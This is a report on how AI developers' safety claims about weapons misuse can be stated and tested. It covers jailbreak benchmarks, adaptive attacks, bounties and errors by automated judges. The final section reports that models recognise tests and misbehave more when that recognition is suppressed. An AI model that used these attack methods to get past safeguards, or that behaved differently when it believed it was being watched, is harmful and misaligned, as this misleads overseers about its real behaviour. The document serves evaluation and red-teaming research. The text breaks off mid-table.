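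A company making an uplift claim concedes that its chatbot can be jailbroken but argues that this doesn't matter, because users gain little they couldn't get elsewhere. For example, a customer who tricks the phone company's bot into quoting the rival's price has gained nothing, because that price is on the rival's website. For weapons, testing an uplift claim requires trials with people, which are hard to run. Marshall and colleagues describe a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without mid-2025 models. It found no significant overall uplift, but this is weak evidence because so many people in both groups failed to finish.

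If the repair time in a safety claim is measured from when somebody reports a failure, a developer that never looks for failures can have a perfect record. An auditor can avoid this problem by using an unreported jailbreak from an ordinary account and timing the developer's response. The auditor should then test the repair, which AISI could not do for the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safeguards.

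### When the system lacks the ability

A jailbreak does not undermine an inability claim, because it gets past a model's refusals without giving the model new abilities. In the version that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, by identifying specific dangerous abilities and giving evidence that the system has none of them.

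The claim has to cover the whole system, because tools can supply what the model lacks. A bot that never learned a competitor's prices can still find them if it can search the web. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends testing the model together with all its tools, rather than the base model alone.

An auditor has to test the claim on a version without safeguards, because a refusal and a lack of knowledge can produce the same score. A model that answers 5% of a set of chemistry questions correctly may know very little chemistry, or it may know nearly all the answers and refuse to give them. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that evaluates models before release, therefore asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, as well as a version close to the product. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection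 of developers' rules, Microsoft's lowest risk level for weapons covers both a model that "does not respond" to such queries and one that gives only public information. Under that wording, a model with dangerous knowledge could get the lowest rating unless the evaluators switch off its refusals.

Even with the safeguards switched off, testers can underestimate a model, because it may fail a task with a clumsy prompt and succeed with a better one. The evidence therefore depends on how well they draw out the ability. By METR's count, seven of twelve developers' policies include a commitment to test in a way that avoids underestimating the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, so that outsiders can see what a developer tested, by what method, and how the results affected its decisions.

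Comparing a new model with older ones requires less work than some other forms of evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already evaluated. This is reasonable for a small model but riskier for a series of increasingly capable ones, because each finding of "about the same as the last" can hide a small gain, and the gains add up.

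The claim gets weaker over time even if the model doesn't change, as people find better prompts and build better software around it. Buhl and colleagues leave a margin in their sketch for a year of such improvements and for further training. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

In biology, developers of the leading models can mostly no longer claim that their models are unable to cause serious harm. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and that all four rely on safeguards instead. Developers still make some inability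 claims, but about harder tasks. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic accepts that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards known biological weapons, but maintains that the model falls short of the company's next threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons.

### What every claim has to fix

Every safety claim has to specify the area of harm, the type of user, the product and access tier, the model version, the number of tries allowed and an end date. Changing any of these can make a true claim false.

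Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. Experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but found none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas of harm, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The claim that Grok 4.5 is "harder to jailbreak than its predecessor" would therefore be true only for biology.

The type of user matters because safeguards that stop one attacker may barely slow another. The American research institute RAND (2026) argues that cutting off information and materials may be enough to disrupt a lone individual, but that a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to disrupt. A test with students is therefore poor evidence about a state laboratory.

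The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all run programmes that vet users for access to advanced capabilities. A safety claim tested on the public product does not cover these users, even if they use the same model.

A model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the risky questions they tested in May 2026 and 73.5% in July. They attribute the change to safeguards that Google altered after release. An auditor's report from May would have been badly out of date by July. A safety claim should therefore give both the model's name and the date of its safeguards.

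The number of tries can matter even when nobody uses a jailbreak. Marshall and colleagues asked each question ten times. Every model refused the same ten questions at least seven times, but only four of those questions drew a refusal from every model every time. A claim that a chatbot will refuse a question asked once is much easier to meet than a claim that it will refuse all ten times.

With an end date, a buyer knows when to stop relying on the claim. Some events should end the claim sooner, such as a new model, a new tool or the publication of an easier jailbreak.

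### Rewriting "our assistant will not help build weapons"

Suppose the assistant is a capable model on the developer's own website, so that the inability claim is no longer available and an effort claim is the natural choice. The developer might write the following, in which the product and the numbers are invented:

> This claim covers Assistant 4.2, with the safeguards of 15 October 2026, from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027. Fewer than one in seven people with a biology degree but no jailbreaking experience could find a technique that makes Assistant 4.2 give correct and usable answers to most of the questions about making biological weapons on the auditor's sealed list. Each person would have up to 40 hours, 2,000 prompts and one ordinary paid account on our website.

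Nobody would put this on a billboard, but an auditor can test it. Each phrase leaves something out.

| Phrase | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Between 1 November 2026 and 30 April 2027 | Use after April, when attackers will have better techniques |
| Fewer than one in seven | Any promise that nobody will succeed |
| A biology degree but no experience of jailbreaking | Professional attackers, trained weapons scientists, state programmes |
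| Within 40 hours and 2,000 prompts | Very patient people, and programs that send prompts by the thousand |
| One ordinary paid account on our website | Vetted researchers, other companies' products built on the model, work spread over several accounts |
| Assistant 4.2, with the safeguards of 15 October 2026 | Other models, and later changes to the filters |
| Correct and usable answers | Wrong or vague answers, including ones that merely approve of the idea |
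| Most of the questions on the auditor's sealed list | Narrow jailbreaks that work on one or two questions |
| About making biological weapons | Guns, explosives, chemical weapons, malware |

To test the claim, the auditor recruits twenty people who fit the description, gives them accounts and 40 hours each, and pays a bonus for success. Specialists then check the answers. If all twenty fail, the success rate could still be up to 14%, at 95% confidence, which is where "one in seven" comes from. Without that phrase, the sentence would be another absolute claim, which twenty failures could not support. To claim fewer than one in a hundred, the auditor would need about 300 people and 12,000 hours.

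The test takes place in October, and the claim runs until April. It depends on nobody publishing an easier jailbreak before then, so the developer should add that the claim lapses if somebody does. The test questions have to stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to refuse those questions and few others.

The developer may want to make other claims alongside this one. A jailbreak that works for only one question could still be dangerous, and a repair claim would at least commit the developer to closing it quickly. The developer also needs a rate claim to cover users who come across dangerous material by accident.

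### Three published claims

*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta claimed a 98% bioweapons refusal rate for its model Muse Spark. The figure comes with an area of harm and a model, but a buyer needs the other four details to use it. It could mean that the model always refuses 98 questions in a hundred and always answers the other two, a gap that Meta could find and close. It could also mean that every question has a 2% chance of getting an answer each time someone asks it. Someone who asked fifty times would then have about a 64% chance of getting an answer, and anyone who kept asking would eventually get one.

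Anthropic's position that Claude Opus 4.8 does not reach the threshold for helping experts towards novel biological weapons does better against the list. It specifies the harm, the user and the model version. A claim that a model is unable to do something does not depend much on the access tier or the number of tries, provided that the evaluators tested without safeguards and tried hard. The claim still needs an end date and a definition of how much help would count.

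OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR quotes, sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the assistance against the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is a good idea because a developer that compares its model with current products can call a dangerous chatbot harmless when its competitors' chatbots are equally dangerous. The weak point is the word "meaningful", since two honest auditors could disagree about whether the assistance measured in the same trial qualifies.

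Vague wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

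Replacing the word with a number helps only if somebody can measure the number. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. That definition is precise, but no test of a chatbot could measure such a chance. A developer would have to infer it from a chain of estimates, each open to dispute. A claim such as "forty hours, twenty people, no successes" is much more useful to an auditor, even though it is further from what the public cares about.

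### GovAI's proposed common standard

When every developer words its own safety claims, buyers cannot compare them. In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a remedy for claims about biological misuse in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The first two of its seven recommendations concern comparison between companies. Each company would report its safeguards' results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk and with the false-positive rate. It would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have.

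The third recommendation is to judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. The next two are that a company specify how its requirements tighten as a model offers more biological uplift, and how it reassesses its safeguards when new findings emerge. The last two are to provide trusted-access programmes for vetted scientists and to add oversight wherever a programme relaxes the model's restrictions.

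The report should include the false-positive rate because a developer can raise a chatbot's refusal score by making it refuse too much. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score, 96.4%, but gave proper answers to only 76.3% of the questions it should have answered. A higher refusal score does not always come with many more false positives. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a large gain in refusals between May and July and lost very little on the harmless questions.

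GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model and miss other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a way to combine results for all of these into composite "safeguard levels", which would indicate whether a deployment is adequate against different kinds of attacker. A buyer could then check one grade instead of many separate results.

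The usefulness of that grade would depend on how evaluators combine the parts. An attacker may have to get past a product's account check, its filter and the model's refusals, so a strong filter can partly make up for weak refusals. But if a developer sells the same model through a well-guarded website and a poorly guarded phone app, the attacker will choose the app, and an average of the two would overstate the protection. Reporting each configuration separately avoids this, and is probably the recommendation that would change current practice most.

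### When the public hears "safe"

One objection to precise claims is that most people will never read them. If a developer publishes a claim about biology graduates and 2,000 prompts, a newspaper may report that the assistant has passed a safety test, and the public may conclude that it is safe. On this view, a narrow claim can mislead more than a vague one because there is real testing behind it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism from other industries, that safety cases create a false sense of assurance.

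The developer also chooses the scope of the claim, which makes the objection stronger. On one model that AISI attacked, biology was far better defended than some other areas. A developer that published only the biology result would be accurately reporting its best-defended area while leaving out the weaker ones.

A developer can put the scope of a safety claim next to the claim, in the same size of type. Timm and colleagues do something like this with FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, a set of common attacks that a model should withstand. They write in their summary that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model", but that failing it shows the model lacks state-of-the-art security. A reader who sees only the word "passed" will still miss this, but a journalist or a buyer's lawyer should be expected to read it.

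A narrow safety claim avoids being mistaken for a general assurance only if it also states what was not tested and which safeguards failed. "Tested for biological weapons" is accurate, but "tested for biological weapons; not tested for explosives; testers bypassed the cyber safeguards in six hours" is much harder to misread. A broad claim, such as that a chatbot "will not help build weapons", is either already false or loose enough that the developer can explain away each failure as something the claim never covered. An outsider can at least prove a narrow claim wrong, which also matters if regulators or courts take an interest in it.

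## Testing how easily prompts get past the safeguards

A safety claim that specifies biology graduates, forty hours and 2,000 prompts already describes most of the test needed to check it. Most published tests of chatbots instead start with a set of known attacks, and the reader has to work out which claim the result supports.

In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to first state what their safeguards must achieve, then describe them, gather evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify their conclusion. Attacking the chatbot is part of the third step, gathering evidence. Testers need the requirements set in the first step to decide whether a 5% failure rate, for example, is a good result.

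### Choices to make before the first prompt

The tester has to turn each area of harm into requests. This is difficult because many requests are harmful only because of their stated purpose, and without it they are innocent questions. Timm and colleagues therefore assembled 180 technical requests that have little innocent use however they are worded, and another 180 in which the bad intent is plain. Two specialists rated each technical request. They agreed less on chemistry and explosives than on the other areas, probably because legitimate industries need much of the same information.

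Next, testers decide what skill, money, number of tries and kind of access the attacker has. The phone company's likely attacker is a bored customer with ten minutes to spare. The company would learn little about what he could do from a test with thousands of automated prompts, though such a test would make sense for malware. Testers can fix the attacks in advance or adapt them to the chatbot's answers. Another language model usually judges the answers, because a large test produces hundreds of thousands of them.

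The attack success rate alone does not show whether one technique works on every request. Suppose a tester tries ten techniques on each of a hundred requests, and a hundred of the thousand attempts succeed, giving a rate of 10%. Each technique may have worked on a different ten requests, so an attacker would have to search again for every new question. Or one technique may have worked on all hundred while the other nine failed, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

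Three tests from 2026 show how far these choices can differ: the MLCommons benchmark, FAR.AI's leaderboard, and Franco's (2026) attacks on three Anthropic models, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*.

| | Maple and colleagues | Timm and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Eight downloadable models | Four leading hosted models, and three earlier ones | Three hosted models from one developer |
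| Requests | 264, on eleven kinds of harm | 360, on weapons and cyber attacks | 7,826, on ten kinds of harm |
| Attacks | Eleven known techniques | 1,500 fixed combinations of techniques | Four families, two of them adaptive |
| Judge | A group of models that scores in stages | Three automated scores, all of which must pass a threshold | One model, then a panel of five, of which four must agree |
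| Measure | Rise in the share of unsafe answers | Number of universal jailbreaks, and their cost | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Main result | From 11.08% to 18.65% | Hundreds on two models, none on two others | From 2.72% to 8.19%, depending on the model |

### Known attacks and the Resilience Gap

Maple and colleagues put the same requests to each model with and without a jailbreak, and call the difference the Resilience Gap:

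Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

Across the eight models, the Resilience Gap was 7.57 percentage points (88.92% − 81.35%). Comparing results with and without the attacks separates their effect from general laxity. If the phone company's bot quotes rivals' prices to 60% of the people who simply ask, a jailbreak that also succeeds 60% of the time has added nothing. The bot's Resilience Gap is then zero, which looks excellent in a ranking, so the gap needs to be reported with the rate for plain requests.

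Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for the harms that the models had refused most often. The rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes, while it fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack can only remove refusals that exist, so it can raise the rate most where models usually refuse. However, the rates without attacks come from small samples. With 24 requests per harm and eight models, 1.56% is three answers out of 192.

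The gap also differed by model size. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, and the overall average implies a gap of roughly zero for the five large ones. The three models that did better under attack, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, are all large.

Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A model may fail to decode a disguised request and give a harmless reply. The judge may fail to decode a disguised answer and rate it safe. Or the model may detect signs of a jailbreak and refuse for that reason, regardless of the underlying request. The first reason seems less likely for large models, which are generally better at decoding. The selection of requests may also have contributed. The benchmark includes only requests that drew at least two answers judged unsafe from twelve screening models. With a judge prone to false alarms, this favours requests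 whose plain versions trigger them.

A tester could tell these explanations apart with fairly little work. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether the model or the judge had misunderstood. To check whether the model is reacting to the jailbreak's wrapping, the tester can put a harmless request inside it. If a company's bot then refuses to give the company's opening hours, it has learned to refuse the wrapping. That may still be useful protection, since few honest customers write that way, but it gives no assurance that the bot would refuse a harmful request in a new wrapping.

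Fixed attacks are good for comparing systems and for checking whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. They are much weaker evidence about attacks nobody has listed, and developers can train against them once they become public. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason, although it drew the underlying requests from a public practice set. Readers can't compare its scores across editions, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since the previous release, in which the gap was 19.8 points.

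Success rates also depend on the kind of attack. In the MLCommons test, role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoded text, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the wording each did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Disguises alone now almost never work against the leading hosted models. Franco made 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models with fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play, and confirmed 80 harmful answers from one and 17 from the other. A developer that advertises such a model's resistance to known disguises is therefore claiming very little.

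### Random combinations and an experienced attacker

Testers can go beyond a fixed list by recombining its parts. Timm and colleagues' 1,000 random jailbreaks and the 500 by an experienced red-teamer were all built from 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Running all 1,500 on every request would have cost too much, so they first tested each one on eight requests in an area of harm and tried those that passed on 24 more. They then ran the jailbreaks that still worked at least half the time on all 72 requests, where the cut-off for a universal jailbreak was 75%.

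On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal in at least one area, compared with 231 of the expert's 500. Grok 4.5 was more vulnerable to both methods. Random search and the expert succeeded most in nearly the same areas. Random search therefore takes little effort to show where a system is weak, but its results badly understate what a skilled person can do there.

None of the 1,500 combinations was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. No success in 1,000 random draws implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations work. This is a strong result for the developers, but 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many universal jailbreaks could still exist. AISI's specialists, using other methods and inside information, found some for GPT-5.6.

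The prices also depend on how they are calculated. The figures of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For cyber attacks alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok. But an attacker who needs only one jailbreak still has to confirm that it works reliably, and near-copies of one idea should not count as separate chances to find a jailbreak. When Timm and colleagues allowed for both, the Grok estimate for cyber attacks rose to $206. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The order of the models stayed the same in all their variations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar figures.

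Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that nobody should interpret the results as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security. He is right about the scope, since FAR.AI tested models through their programming interfaces, did not check whether the dangerous answers were correct, and left out much of what a company can do about a suspicious account. But a test needs to be comprehensive only if it is used to support a claim that a system is safe. FAR.AI found 231 working techniques among 500, which is enough to refute the claim that Gemini's refusals and filters withstand common attacks.

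### Attacks that adapt to refusals

Real attackers read the refusal and try again. Programs can do this too. One language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's answer, while a scoring model tracks progress. Timm and colleagues left such attacks out because of their cost, though they note that the attacks are particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

Franco used two adaptive methods. The more successful one, a tree search, follows several lines of attack at once and drops the unpromising ones. He also tested a persuasion method that rewords each request once, for instance with an appeal to authority, and doesn't adapt to the model's answer. He ran the tree search and the persuasion method on all three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 requests.

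| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the least robust. Attacks succeeded against it three times as often as against its predecessor. A buyer who assumed the update was at least as safe would have been wrong, though not for every harm. Under tree search, the attack success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% for Fable 5 to 5.49% for Fable 5.1.

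The lower half of the table shows that Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts. When it did answer, tree search succeeded about as often as against Opus 4.8. An empty reply counts as protection in a safety claim about the system as Franco accessed it, so 5.02% is the right figure for that claim. The 9.74% figure is better for an engineer who wants to know how well the model resists when it answers. A developer might also achieve 5.02% by blocking too many harmless requests, which this test did not measure.

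The models differ in how well they resist persuasion, however one counts, but part of the difference may come from the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, with a newer model writing the attacks. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates about equally and should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. This is reasonable, but the success of a single rewording depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes, so a better writer could raise that success rate the most. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. He defends the direction of the result and treats its size as uncertain.

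Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The lab develops HackAgent, the program that ran the attacks. He is independent of Anthropic, which makes the study more valuable than a developer's own figures. But his lab has some interest in its tool succeeding, and he is the only author. To guard against bias, he relied mainly on a panel of judges from five companies and kept their individual verdicts. Nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand, which is the study's main gap. He also did not simulate all the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a finished product.

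Franco and FAR.AI counted different things when they tested Fable 5, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Franco confirmed 426 harmful answers from tree search and persuasion, while Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. A technique that works on one request in twenty adds to Franco's total but falls far short of FAR.AI's cut-off. The harms differ as well. Only four of the 426 answers concerned cybersecurity, and Fable 5 did much worse on misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test.

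An adaptive attack depends on the quality of the models that write and score its attempts, so its failure may reflect a weak attacker. More computing time helps less than one might expect. Against Fable 5.1, 364 of the 670 successes recorded by the tree search's own scorer came at the first step.

### Specialists and public bounties

AISI's specialists have shown that people still find jailbreaks that automated tests miss. A red team's most useful finding is a new technique, because the developer can then look for related weaknesses. But a few weeks of work by a few experts does not give a success rate, and another team might take half or twice as long. The test report should therefore state the testers' hours, their experience and what they knew about the defences, particularly if they found nothing.

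A public bounty opens testing to many people instead of a few experts. Before releasing a new set of classifiers, Anthropic invited 183 people to attack an early version, and in more than 3,000 hours none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it opened a later version to the public. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had changed, so the public participants were not necessarily better at finding jailbreaks than the invited group, but the result shows that 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak can be weak evidence about the next version.

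Bounties miss people who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it. If nobody claims a small reward, the system may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to interest skilled attackers. The developer can help readers judge which is more likely by publishing how many people made a serious attempt and how long they spent.

### How judges get it wrong

The results of an automated test can vary widely depending on which judge labels the answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same 900 answers and instructions, and had them label each answer as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the model.

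On a second set of 900 answers, one small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled none as compliant, while the judge that Bin Safi used as a reference labelled 128 as compliant. Their labels still matched on 78.0% of the answers. Because the reference judge labelled 71.6% of the set as refusals, a judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have matched it almost as often.

The small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive, particularly when the harmful content was presented as fiction or history. Bin Safi proposes an easy check, printing how many answers received each label. A count of zero compliant answers and 180 evasive ones should prompt anyone to read some of the 180. The reference judge isn't fully reliable either. People who labelled a sample of the first set found more compliance than it did, about 27% against 16.5%.

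Judges also err in the other direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compares four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels and reports an average accuracy only slightly above chance. Accuracy would be higher in a normal test, because this sample included only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But when a chatbot rarely fails, its score depends on the answers that are hard to judge.

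When an attack makes many attempts, a judge's occasional errors can make it appear to succeed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers as harmful, and an attacker tries one request a hundred times and gets only safe answers. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that it flags at least one answer, and the tester then records a jailbreak that never happened. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

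A panel of judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On the same flagged attempts, the strictest of Franco's five judges confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient 66.5%. His ranking of the models also depends on how many votes are needed to confirm an attempt. Opus 4.8 is the least robust of the three models if one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 is the least robust if three or more are required. Fable 5 is the most robust under every voting rule.

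FAR.AI's judge has the opposite weakness, which makes its cut-off for universal jailbreaks harder to reach. Checked against 600 human labels, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the real failures. At those rates, a technique has to work on about 98% of requests before the judge records success on 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the failures, so a technique that worked every time would, on average, be recorded as successful on only two thirds of requests, which is below the cut-off. The miss rate probably varies between techniques, since the expert did find universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of any on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it appears. The miss rate is unknown for the best-defended models. The labelled sample included two earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the human reviewers found no real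 failures among their answers, so the miss rate could not be measured for them.

### Correcting the failure rate

If a tester knows how often the judge errs, simple arithmetic can correct the result. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 answers, an observed failure rate of 5%. Human checks have shown that it catches 80% of failures and clears 97% of safe answers, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. The corrected rate is:

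(observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (5% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) ≈ 2.6%

About 26 answers were real failures. The judge flagged 21 of them and missed 5. It also flagged 29 of the 974 safe answers, so more than half of its flags were wrong.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Here that gives 2.1%. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back the failures the judge missed.

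When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The corrected rate would be 5.1% if the judge cleared 99% of safe answers instead of 97%, and zero if it cleared 95%. Estimating the false-alarm rate precisely takes a lot of labelling. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 354 safe answers, and the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate still ran from 1.1% to 4.4%. With that judge, an observed failure rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5.2%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the failures it misses.

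The human labels must also come from answers like those in the test. In the MLCommons check, the judge's false-alarm rate was 37.9%. If that rate held throughout the benchmark, even a model that never gave an unsafe answer would be rated unsafe 37.9% of the time. The measured rate under attack was only 18.65%, so the formula returns a negative number. The judge must therefore have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than in the check. The 859 answers used for the check came from 15 requests, and a single person labelled most of them.

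When the judge flags few answers, reading them is often better than using the formula. A person can read 50 flagged answers in an afternoon and remove the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to find. If there are 5 among 950 unflagged answers, a random sample of 100 would probably contain none, so the tester should read more of the answers that came close to the judge's threshold, if the judge gives scores. The tester also has to read each answer to the end. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks he examined opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, and then supplied what the attacker wanted.

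### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfect judge can only score how a model behaves in a test, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and conversations, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants.

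Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that in about 13% of conversations run by an automated auditor, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. More capable models are probably at least as good at distinguishing tests from real use.

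A chatbot's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on the result. Suppose the phone company's bot recognises 800 of 1,000 test conversations as tests and never reveals the rival's price in them, but reveals it in 20 of the other 200. The measured rate is 2%, but it could be 10% with real customers, because they don't write like testers.

The distortion may be smaller for jailbreak tests, because a real jailbreak often looks as artificial as a tester's. But some attackers tell a plausible story about their job and ask for help in ordinary language. A test that uses only bare requests and obvious tricks would not show how the chatbot responds to these attackers.

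A tester can model the conversations on real ones, with typing errors, irrelevant details and a believable reason for asking, and can keep them private so that they don't end up in training data. Some developers can provide the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which the tester can search for remarks about being tested. The tester can then report the results with and without the conversations that contain such remarks. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and only someone with access to its internal activity can look further. If the phone company's tester can tell the two groups apart, the report should give the 10% as well as the 2%.

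## What a test result says about real use

Suppose the phone company's tester has dealt with all of these problems. The test conversations are a random sample of real ones, a person has read every answer, and none of the 3,000 answers contains a rival's price. The company now wants to know what to expect from the next ten million conversations.

### No failures in 3,000 conversations

If the bot fails in a share p of conversations, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

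(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If 3,000 test conversations produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

Over ten million similar conversations, a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures. That figure is an upper bound and not a forecast, since the true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the bound to 100 failures in ten million, the tester would need 300,000 clean conversations. For a harm so serious that even one failure in ten million is too many, the test would need 30 million clean conversations, three times as many as the real conversations it is meant to predict. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman,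 2026) points out that outputs testers have almost no chance of seeing will still turn up after release.

The bound on the failure rate rises if the conversations are not independent. If the tester took 30 questions and reworded each a hundred times, the 3,000 conversations may give little more information than 30 independent ones, for which the bound is about 10%. An automated judge that misses a quarter of the failures raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.13%. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise it to 0.16%.

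### An attacker who keeps trying

The rule of three also requires future requests to resemble the tested ones. Ordinary customers more or less meet this condition. Attackers don't, because they choose their prompts and try again after a refusal. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so even the identical prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

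chance of at least one success in N tries = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 1,000 independent attempts and 95% over 3,000. A program can send that many prompts in an afternoon.

This calculation can also be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that every request is equally likely to fail. For example, two bots might both fail on 0.1% of tries. One fails at that rate on every request, while the other fails on 10% of tries for one request in a hundred and never on the rest.

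| Tries per request | Requests answered if all are equally weak | Requests answered if 1% are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

A tester who makes each request once cannot tell these bots apart. Making each of 100 requests 100 times would show the difference. Each bot would fail about ten times on average, but one bot's failures would be spread over about ten requests, while the other's would fall on about one.

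If weakness is concentrated in 1% of requests rather than spread evenly, an attacker who needs one particular answer is less likely to get it, since it is probably among the 99% that the chatbot never gives. But the weak requests are easier to exploit, and ten tries at one of them succeed 65% of the time. The developer therefore needs to know which requests are weak as well as how many.

### Asking 10,000 times

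Real models vary in how evenly they fail. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five downloadable models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Each model first answered every request once, always using its most likely next word. The researchers then generated 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

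| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
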